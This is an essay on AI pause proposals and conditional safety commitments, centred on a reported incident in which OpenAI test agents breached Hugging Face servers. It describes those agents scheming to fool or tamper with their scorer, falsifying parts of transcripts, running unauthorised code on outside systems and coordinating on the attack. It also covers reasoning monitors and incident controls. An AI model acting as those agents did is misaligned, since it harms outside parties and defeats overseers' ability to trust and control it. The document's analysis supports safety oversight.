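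Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by the wrong method, so they looked for ways to fool it or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the transcripts, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

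One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while a few refused. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

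Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. These limits make the finer details of their report less certain. OpenAI agrees on what the agents in the transcripts did but puts more weight on a simpler motive, cheating by looking up solutions.

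### The warnings OpenAI missed

In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents overloaded the software system until it failed. The security team's repair erased the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders who handled the failure did not know about the message board or what it meant.

The agents rebuilt the board by 8 July and were soon running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Three days later, OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity inside the company's own network. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks began.

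OpenAI does not say that any published capability threshold gave warning of the attack. A threshold that governed only the release of models could not have prevented it, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research. The test was partly meant to find out which safeguards OpenAI's models would need before release, so OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its products have. The first if-then commitments focused closely on how often developers should test their models and how wide the safety margin should be, and less on the possibility that a model would do damage during a test.

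Testing against a capability threshold could have shown, at most, that the models were able to carry out such an attack. In 2023, Hubinger thought it was more important to know whether a model would do something dangerous than whether it could, but nobody could yet reliably test what a model would do. OpenAI did not build a test of how readily its models attack infrastructure until after the incident.

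OpenAI already had these safeguards, but no rule required it to use them in this case. It later found that, on this benchmark, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make its models more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the attack. Still, an if-then commitment to run such monitoring whenever a model could attack computer systems, including during tests, might well have stopped the agents in time.

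METR had documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies before the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It responded to the attack by urging companies to record such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated in depth.

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on its latest models intended for release. By late August some work was resuming, but the largest planned training run was still on hold while the company looked for evidence from smaller runs that its models were better aligned. The halt was conditional and, by OpenAI's account, costly, but OpenAI devised it after the danger had appeared.

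Two of OpenAI's new rules look much more like if-then commitments. The first requires monitoring of written reasoning for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Under the second, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule specifies in advance who has the burden of proof, which most published thresholds had left open. But it applies to a single activity, and stopping that for an hour is far easier than stopping the development of a model.

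Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

### Employees ask for the means to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter warning of "a real risk" that automated research would speed up AI progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

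Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 people signed the letter. They included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it. An early count using staff numbers from LinkedIn found that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. Most employees had not signed, but the letter showed that some people inside the labs also wanted a slowdown.

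Like the if-then commitments of 2023 and 2024, the letter attracted support because people could back it without agreeing on how large the risk was or whether the time had come to act. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing AI development might be necessary, but that failing to plan for it would be negligent. OpenAI, in its endorsement, placed the need "at some point in the future".

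But unlike an if-then commitment, the letter did not specify what would show that the time had come or who would decide. That made it easier to sign but much less useful once an emergency began.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter understated the danger. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was small or overwhelming. He also complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's models breaking out of their test environments, while signatories might mean future AI that replaces humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was right, because a blunter letter would have won fewer signatures. Stix and Maas had warned about agreements that hide the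 parties' differences without producing a usable policy, though this letter did at least produce a specific request to the government.

### Amodei's two reasons for slowing down

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), urging companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He called this "pacing" and distinguished it from halting training or technical progress.

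One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every leading company to behave as though the attack had happened to it.

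This danger would have met Karnofsky's 2024 guideline for choosing capability thresholds, which was a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage. Amodei's 6 to 12 months is also close to the nine-month lead time in the earlier illustrative calculation. But he based the estimate on his own judgement of a trend and an incident, not on a safety margin in a published test.

In August, Anthropic's risk report had still rated the risks from misaligned models and from automated research as "low". That rating is compatible with Amodei's warning, since the report assessed existing models and he was writing about future ones. But a government that waited for a developer to report high risk would have had no reason to act when that developer's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down.

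Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
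3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The first step addresses a weakness that if-then commitments had from the beginning: each company judged whether it had kept its own. It also comes closest to something Anthropic could do without its rivals. But an evaluator can only check commitments that a company has made, and in February Anthropic had removed its most important one.

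Amodei thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the simple ones they had. He compared the idea to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that by 2026 even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because models had become an excellent source of evidence about what goes wrong. This is a serious objection to the March 2023 letter, but Karnofsky thought in 2023 that researchers could already learn a great deal from existing models. Amodei's argument also leaves out other uses of the time. Governments could have spent a pause in 2023 setting up regulators and methods of verification, which were still missing three years later.

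### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he had ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

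- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that problems get fixed

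The accord's wording about unintended access responded to the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents disclosed by other signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission, and Meta had also disclosed an incident. The accord's auditors might also notice gaps like the one at OpenAI, which had a good monitor but did not run it on internal tests.

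None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a duty to delay. At Seoul in 2024, before any of these incidents, sixteen companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds. The accord is a weaker promise, even though the evidence of danger was much stronger by then. It created no legal requirements but left open the possibility that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

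Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start", and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

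There was less progress on Amodei's third step. At a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, the White House moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had refused to go further. A hotline could give each country earlier warning of an accident in the other, but it does not commit either to slowing down.

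### A proposed law with five principles

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess risks, including those from misalignment and weak security, each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
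2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations licensed by them, would test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly an employee's access would judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate and worked as described.
4. **A speed limit.** For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen this wait substantially.
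5. **Pacing the frontier.** This would govern the rate at which companies build more capable models.

By November, Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had proposed only a power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Extending that power to training was sensible after the Hugging Face attack, since the model that drove the attack was never on sale.

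For pacing, Amodei sees promise in "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless their safety and security have improved to match. This is an if-then commitment that would bind every developer, as defenders of the idea had originally hoped. It would put into federal law a halt that California and New York had dropped from their bills, and that Anthropic had dropped from its own policy nine months earlier.

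Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, supports the first three principles and thinks the government should have the power to block models. But he and his colleagues would rather pace development by capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. One reason is that risk assessment is too immature for officials to avoid contested judgements about individual models. The grey zone in biology and METR's difficulty with Anthropic's research threshold support this view. Under a cap, officials would still have to decide what counts as AI research, but they could act without knowing how dangerous each model was.

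Amodei also addressed two questions that had divided supporters of regulation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as wanting any federal bill to be "primarily" a floor, leaving states free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with this, and with Amodei's view that a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

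### Was the November delay an if-then commitment?

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. The company had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models. It planned to use the delay to make those improvements and would wait longer if necessary.

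The delay worked as the "then" part of an if-then commitment should. Anthropic found that it lacked safeguards it required, so it held back the model before training started, when there were no weights to steal.

However, the delay was mostly a discretionary decision. No test result or capability threshold triggered it, and Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. Anthropic adopted the standard shortly before applying it, and its leaders decide when the company has met it. They could have chosen a lower standard, or trained the model while improving security. Outsiders could not have predicted the delay from a published rule, and they cannot count on another in similar circumstances. Anthropic had this kind of decision in mind in July, when it wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where its policy did not require it.

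The decision still weakens part of the case that Anthropic made in February. Karnofsky had expected a pause by Anthropic alone to make the company look deluded and help its rivals. Six weeks is much shorter than the pauses he had in mind, but Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic could accept such a delay without a commitment, it could probably have kept a commitment to delays of that length.

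Commenters on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, debated how much Anthropic had given up. One asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception. A third pointed to other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Anthropic could settle the question by having its embedded evaluators report on what its computers were doing during the six weeks.

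Anthropic's other new measure was clearer. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into better capabilities. The wait applies regardless of safety test results or what competitors do, so it is a very short pause on one use of a model rather than an if-then commitment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but he was unwilling to adopt one that long unless his rivals did too, which is the same collective action problem that Anthropic had described in February.

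### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how long the measures would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Estimated delay, Lifland | Estimated delay to superintelligence, Gould and Bostock |
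|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for automated research; 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

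The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the company will have had six more weeks to improve its methods, so it will have lost much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the model somewhat understates the effect. A wait for each new AI model matters more because the delays accumulate, but researchers can keep working with the previous one while they wait, which is only slightly worse.

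These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Both sets come from one model, so they are not fully independent. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which he considers generous.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year of delay, or 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that ratio, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months. It might take longer, because the benefit per day seems to shrink as the wait gets longer, from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait. Amodei's proposal allows an agency to extend the wait, but the agency would have to extend it a great deal to gain even one year.

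Anthropic delayed pretraining so that it would have better security in place before it trained a more capable model, and these estimates are a poor measure of whether the delay achieved that. If-then commitments are likewise meant to ensure that safeguards are ready first, not to delay a capability for as long as possible. If the weights are much harder to steal in January than they would have been in November, the six-week delay was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. But two or three days give governments almost no additional time to prepare, and the delay doesn't improve safeguards at other companies.

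### Slowing and stopping

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the AI race had to stop, not just slow down as Amodei proposed. After the September essay, he compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei was offering to slow to about 50, Häggström wrote, when "You need to stop the car!" After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, replaced the 50 in his comparison with 85, which he considered more accurate.

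He supposed that Anthropic would need six more generations of Claude before it lost the ability to stop its own AI, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He called this optimistic because the real number of generations might be far lower. His figure also assumes no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock allowed for research continuing with the previous model and estimated only 37 days. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whether or not their competitors do the same.

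Häggström is among those who want companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", a proposal that Scott Alexander argued against in November. One reader of Amodei's essay defended Anthropic by arguing that stopping alone would be a bad bet if, say, AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well with Anthropic in the race and a 60 percent chance if Anthropic leaves the race to others.

The calculation leaves out the second half of the proposal, which is to raise awareness. Suppose a dramatic stop might also persuade governments to agree on a slowdown, and that such an agreement would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. Stopping would then be better if its chance of producing the agreement were above about 57 percent, because 0.95 × 0.57 + 0.60 × 0.43 is roughly 0.80. Few people would be that confident after the White House's response to the Hugging Face attack. But someone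 who thought the outlook was much worse with Anthropic in the race would need far less confidence.

The AI Futures Project wants governments to impose a stop. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. They believe that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down only at home cannot be enough.

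Amodei, by contrast, wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and rarely mentioned international agreements. Mowshowitz complained that he asserted this more than he argued for it. If Amodei is right that safety mostly depends on careful work, a few extra months before each dangerous step might be enough, and conditional rules would suit the problem well. If the necessary research will take many years, a rule requiring adequate safeguards would lead to a long halt anyway, as METR had recognized in 2023.

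AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could, with very little preparation, impose a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside companies. The proposal resembles the American law that Karnofsky said he would probably have welcomed in 2023 as a signal to other countries. The pause would not depend on a test showing that a particular model was dangerous, but the president or Congress would have to be willing to order it, and in autumn 2026 the president was telling AI companies to police themselves.

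## Support for a pause and for conditional rules, 2023 to 2026

By the autumn of 2026, 67 percent of American adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Since 2023, defenders of if-then commitments had assumed that conditional rules were politically feasible and a pause was not. Public opinion gives some reason to doubt that a pause was as infeasible as they had assumed, and the defeat of the California and New York bans suggests that binding conditional rules were harder to enact than they had hoped.

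### Whose agreement each proposal needs

A policy is politically feasible if everyone whose consent it needs would probably give it after a serious effort to persuade them. This test is more useful than asking only whether the policy is popular or whether the current government would accept it, which is often all people mean by the term. A company can adopt an if-then commitment by itself, while a law needs a legislature and usually the signature of a governor or president. A global halt also needs the consent of rival governments.

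By this test, the usual comparison in 2023 was uneven, because it compared a promise that one company could make alone with a halt that every company, and perhaps every country, would have to join. The gap in feasibility narrows if both proposals need the same people's consent. One company can also delay its own work without a danger test, as Anthropic did in November 2026. A law that stops any model without adequate safeguards needs the same votes and signatures as a law that stops all large training runs. The conditional law should still be somewhat easier to pass, because legislators who doubt the danger can expect that it won't stop any models.

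### Polls on the speed of AI

Americans have favoured slower AI development in every recent poll that asked about it, though some of the questions made that answer easy to give. In May 2025, 77 percent of 2,123 adults in an Axios Harris survey wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time" (AURN News, *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, 2025). Few people would object to getting something right the first time, but a Fox News poll that December also raised competition with countries like China. In that poll, 8 in 10 registered voters still preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of those countries (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

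Other pollsters asked only about the speed of AI development. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults from 17 to 23 February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow and 16 percent were unsure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

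The attack on Hugging Face came between these two polls, yet the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed. The comparison is rough, because offering "not sure" as an answer usually lowers the share on either side. But a clear majority already wanted AI to go slower before the attack, and before the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown. This suggests that public opinion was not the main obstacle to a slowdown in the period before the autumn of 2026.

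Agreement between the parties may be weakening. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. Some of the change between the polls may come from how the two organizations ask questions and find respondents. However, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a similar gap developing over a longer period. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals and was 44 percent among conservatives.

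### Why "too fast" is not a vote for a halt

Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want it to slow down a little, to stop altogether, or to stop taking jobs. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would replace him. A pause on training larger models might help him somewhat, but a rule about biological weapons would not. A pollster who asked only about speed would still count him as a supporter of either policy.

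In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, respondents chose which of four options came closest to their view of what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose stopping development of powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent chose slowing down. The poll had 1,202 respondents, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

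In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. Even if this group included everyone who wanted to stop AI development, those people would make up less than half of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published earlier that month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

People who fear extinction do not always support a halt either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, more than twice the share who chose to stop. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent named people using AI to do harm and 33 percent named AI agents acting on their own. Good safeguards might reasonably satisfy people whose main fear is misuse.

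Still, 30 percent is a large minority for a position that Amodei called extreme in 2023.

### Polls that offered both a halt and safety rules

Three polls, including the Quinnipiac poll, each asked their respondents about both some form of halt and some form of safety rule. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The most direct comparison comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June.

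| Poll | Support for a halt | Support for safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause until safety is proven: just under two-thirds | Slow, heavily regulated development: nearly three-quarters |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's: 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards | Mandatory safety and security standards: 66% in the same question |
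| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated: 30% | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development: 86% |

Safety rules were more popular in all three polls, but support for a halt varied widely. Bryson Gillette asked people to rate each approach separately, so they could support more than one, and at least a third must have supported both a pause and heavily regulated development. Some may have agreed with whatever they read. Among the respondents who knew least about AI's abilities, an immediate pause was the second most supported approach, yet 39 percent of them also supported unrestricted development.

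When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between mandatory standards and a ban, they preferred the standards by three to one, and about two-thirds of each party chose them. But when the only alternative was no regulation, the same kind of ban won by 63 percent to 17. Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. This is good evidence that conditional rules could attract a larger coalition than a pause. It also suggests that a government offering voters only a pause or nothing might find a majority for the pause.

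None of the three polls tested a real if-then commitment. The institute's mandatory standards would apply to the most advanced models from the start and would include protections against biological weapons and loss of human control. Its ban was conditional, since it would end when research proved more powerful systems safe. Nobody asked respondents whether a company should wait if a test gave an unclear result, the case on which the sceptic and the worried party disagreed in the earlier example.

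In the Quinnipiac poll, at least 56 percent accepted that safety rules might slow AI down and supported independent standards, but did not choose to stop AI development. On another question, 81 percent said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of innovation and 14 percent said the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

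The public had much less confidence in the AI company leaders who would have to keep voluntary commitments. Seventy-four percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in them. A company can adopt a commitment without the public's trust, but voters are unlikely to accept it as a substitute for law. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22.

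### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is hard to classify as either a pause or a conditional rule, because its proposed prohibition would end once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

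Superintelligence did not yet exist, so a company could have accepted the statement and kept building better models below that level. In that respect, the statement works like a conditional rule with a very high capability threshold. The March 2023 letter, by contrast, would have stopped work on the next model immediately.

This makes the statement easier to support than the letter, but much depends on where superintelligence begins. If AI systems can improve their successors quickly, a developer might cross that threshold before anybody agreed that it was close. The statement would need a test for when the threshold is approaching, with a safety margin, and that test would face the same measurement problems as a responsible scaling policy.

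The company policies have no counterpart to the statement's condition about public support. Bryson Gillette's survey, released just before the statement, indicated that this condition had not been met. Only 16 percent of respondents were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business or as fast as possible. Sixty-four percent opposed developing it before someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe, including 30 percent of all respondents who thought it should never be developed.

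In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 82 percent agreed with a similar idea, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8 percent disagreed. At least 48 percent both agreed with this and preferred standards to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, assuming everyone answered both questions.

Those answers are consistent, because today's systems could improve a lot before they were smarter than humans in every respect. The question format also raised agreement, since people find it easier to agree with a reasonable-sounding sentence than to choose between two policies. Even so, a conditional prohibition on a future technology seems to have much wider support than an immediate ban on the next generation of models. Campaigners who want a halt may do better by asking for a conditional prohibition, if they can explain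 how to tell when it applies.

### Legislators, the White House and China

Public support did not produce a federal halt. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quoted Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, saying that "we need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place". He wanted those rules to include mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. The commenter who told Hubinger in 2023 that a moratorium should last until widely acceptable RSPs were in force took a similar position. Under both proposals, the pause would end once conditional rules were in place, so supporters would not have to choose between the two.

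Van Hollen's call was a statement, and by early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither a moratorium nor binding conditional rules for frontier models. Legislators in California and New York had voted for a conditional halt, but the governors did not consent to it.

Ortutay and Sanders reported that President Trump objected to slowing down because China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China should be a highly important goal of AI policy, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control. Trump therefore gave the race with China more weight than most voters did. But voters rarely face the consequences of losing such a race, and their answers might change if a rival seemed about to overtake the United States.

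The objection that a pause would help China applies to conditional rules too. If an American developer has to stop because its safeguards are late, a Chinese competitor gains as much time as it would from a pause of the same length. A president who doubts the danger might sign a conditional rule, expecting it never to apply. But his support would be fragile, because he would have the strongest reason to oppose a halt when American models were most powerful. In 2026, rival states had not agreed to either proposal.

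Voters also had little reason to reward one party for supporting a halt, and politicians can safely ignore a popular policy if few people will change their vote over it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

Data centres may be an exception, because voters can see them and local officials can refuse to permit them. They featured in major races before the midterm elections. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent preferred a ban on local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was data centres with safety rules, still much more than the 21 percent who chose the ban on more powerful AI over standards. Local bans could slow AI by limiting computing power, although companies might build elsewhere.

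### What Amodei thought possible

Over six months in 2026, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave several reasons for not having sought a pause. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs "have felt like all that was possible". He thought it had been hard in 2023 and 2024 to convince most policymakers and companies that anything beyond a hands-off approach made sense. He also thought it had been unclear what form the risks would take, so a law written too early might impose pointless work on companies and miss the real dangers.

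This account is less favourable to conditional rules than their defenders' was in 2023. If transparency was the most that governments would accept, then a law requiring developers to stop if they lacked adequate safeguards was no more feasible than a pause. Amodei also cited the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. If-then commitments were supposed to avoid this problem by setting out the response in advance. Amodei concluded that lawmakers should gather evidence first and write targeted rules later, which is closer to what Bommasani and colleagues recommended.

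By June he thought the evidence had arrived, pointing to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously frontier AI could threaten computer security. He now wanted the government to regulate models like aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse a release.

In September, Amodei questioned how useful a pause in 2023 would have been, since researchers would have had little to study. He did not argue that governments would have refused one. One of his reasons for slowing down in 2026, that society needs time for public deliberation about how to use the technology, would also have applied in 2023.

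In November Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. These are all mainly reasons not to want a pause. Only the first also bears on whether a pause could work, and it would be much weaker if authoritarian states agreed to stop and others could verify that they had.

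His support for blocking the training of inadequately protected models also makes it hard to separate feasible policies from infeasible ones. If every leading company's next model failed the test, his law would halt training at all of them. He evidently thinks a government that would reject such a halt as a policy could be persuaded to accept it as the result of a rule.

Amodei knows more than most people about what companies and officials would accept. But his company would lose a great deal from a pause, and its leaders' statements about what is realistic influence what officials consider realistic.

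### Whether asking for more makes it possible

Campos made the same complaint in 2023 about organizations that called a moratorium unrealistic. Officials often judge how extreme a proposal is by who supports it. If experts who privately prefer a halt ask only for transparency, officials may conclude that a halt has no serious support. The experts will then take that reaction as proof that they were right not to ask for a halt.

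Public opinion gives this argument some support. Most Americans already wanted slower development while experts in Washington were still asking for transparency, so stricter proposals might have been more feasible than the experts thought. Views within the field also changed quickly. Before 2022, very few of the people worried about AI risk were demanding strict regulation, but by late 2023 such demands were common.

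In autumn 2026, after a serious incident and with public opinion on his side, the head of a leading company asked the whole industry to slow down. The resulting accord did not require companies to delay. Experts can make a proposal respectable by supporting it, but they cannot make a president agree to it. Still, a few months of requests is a short trial, and the most prominent person asking continued to describe a full pause as undesirable.

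Developers may not be as united as their leaders' statements suggest. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52 percent of people working in AI and machine learning supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group. The subsample was probably small, and most of these respondents probably did not work at leading labs. Still, the employees who signed the July letter may not speak for the whole profession.

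### Could a pause become permanent?

Some opponents of a pause have feared that governments would never lift it. Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of some of its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the shutdown became part of a permanent phase-out. Bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable human genes have also lasted, with no clear end.

The danger of an AI pause lasting too long is greatest if developers must prove safety before work resumes. A sufficiently capable model might hide its intentions even under close examination, so the proof might not arrive for decades. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as protecting their jobs, would then have an existing ban to defend. Governments might also hesitate to end a pause if they expected capabilities to jump suddenly afterward.

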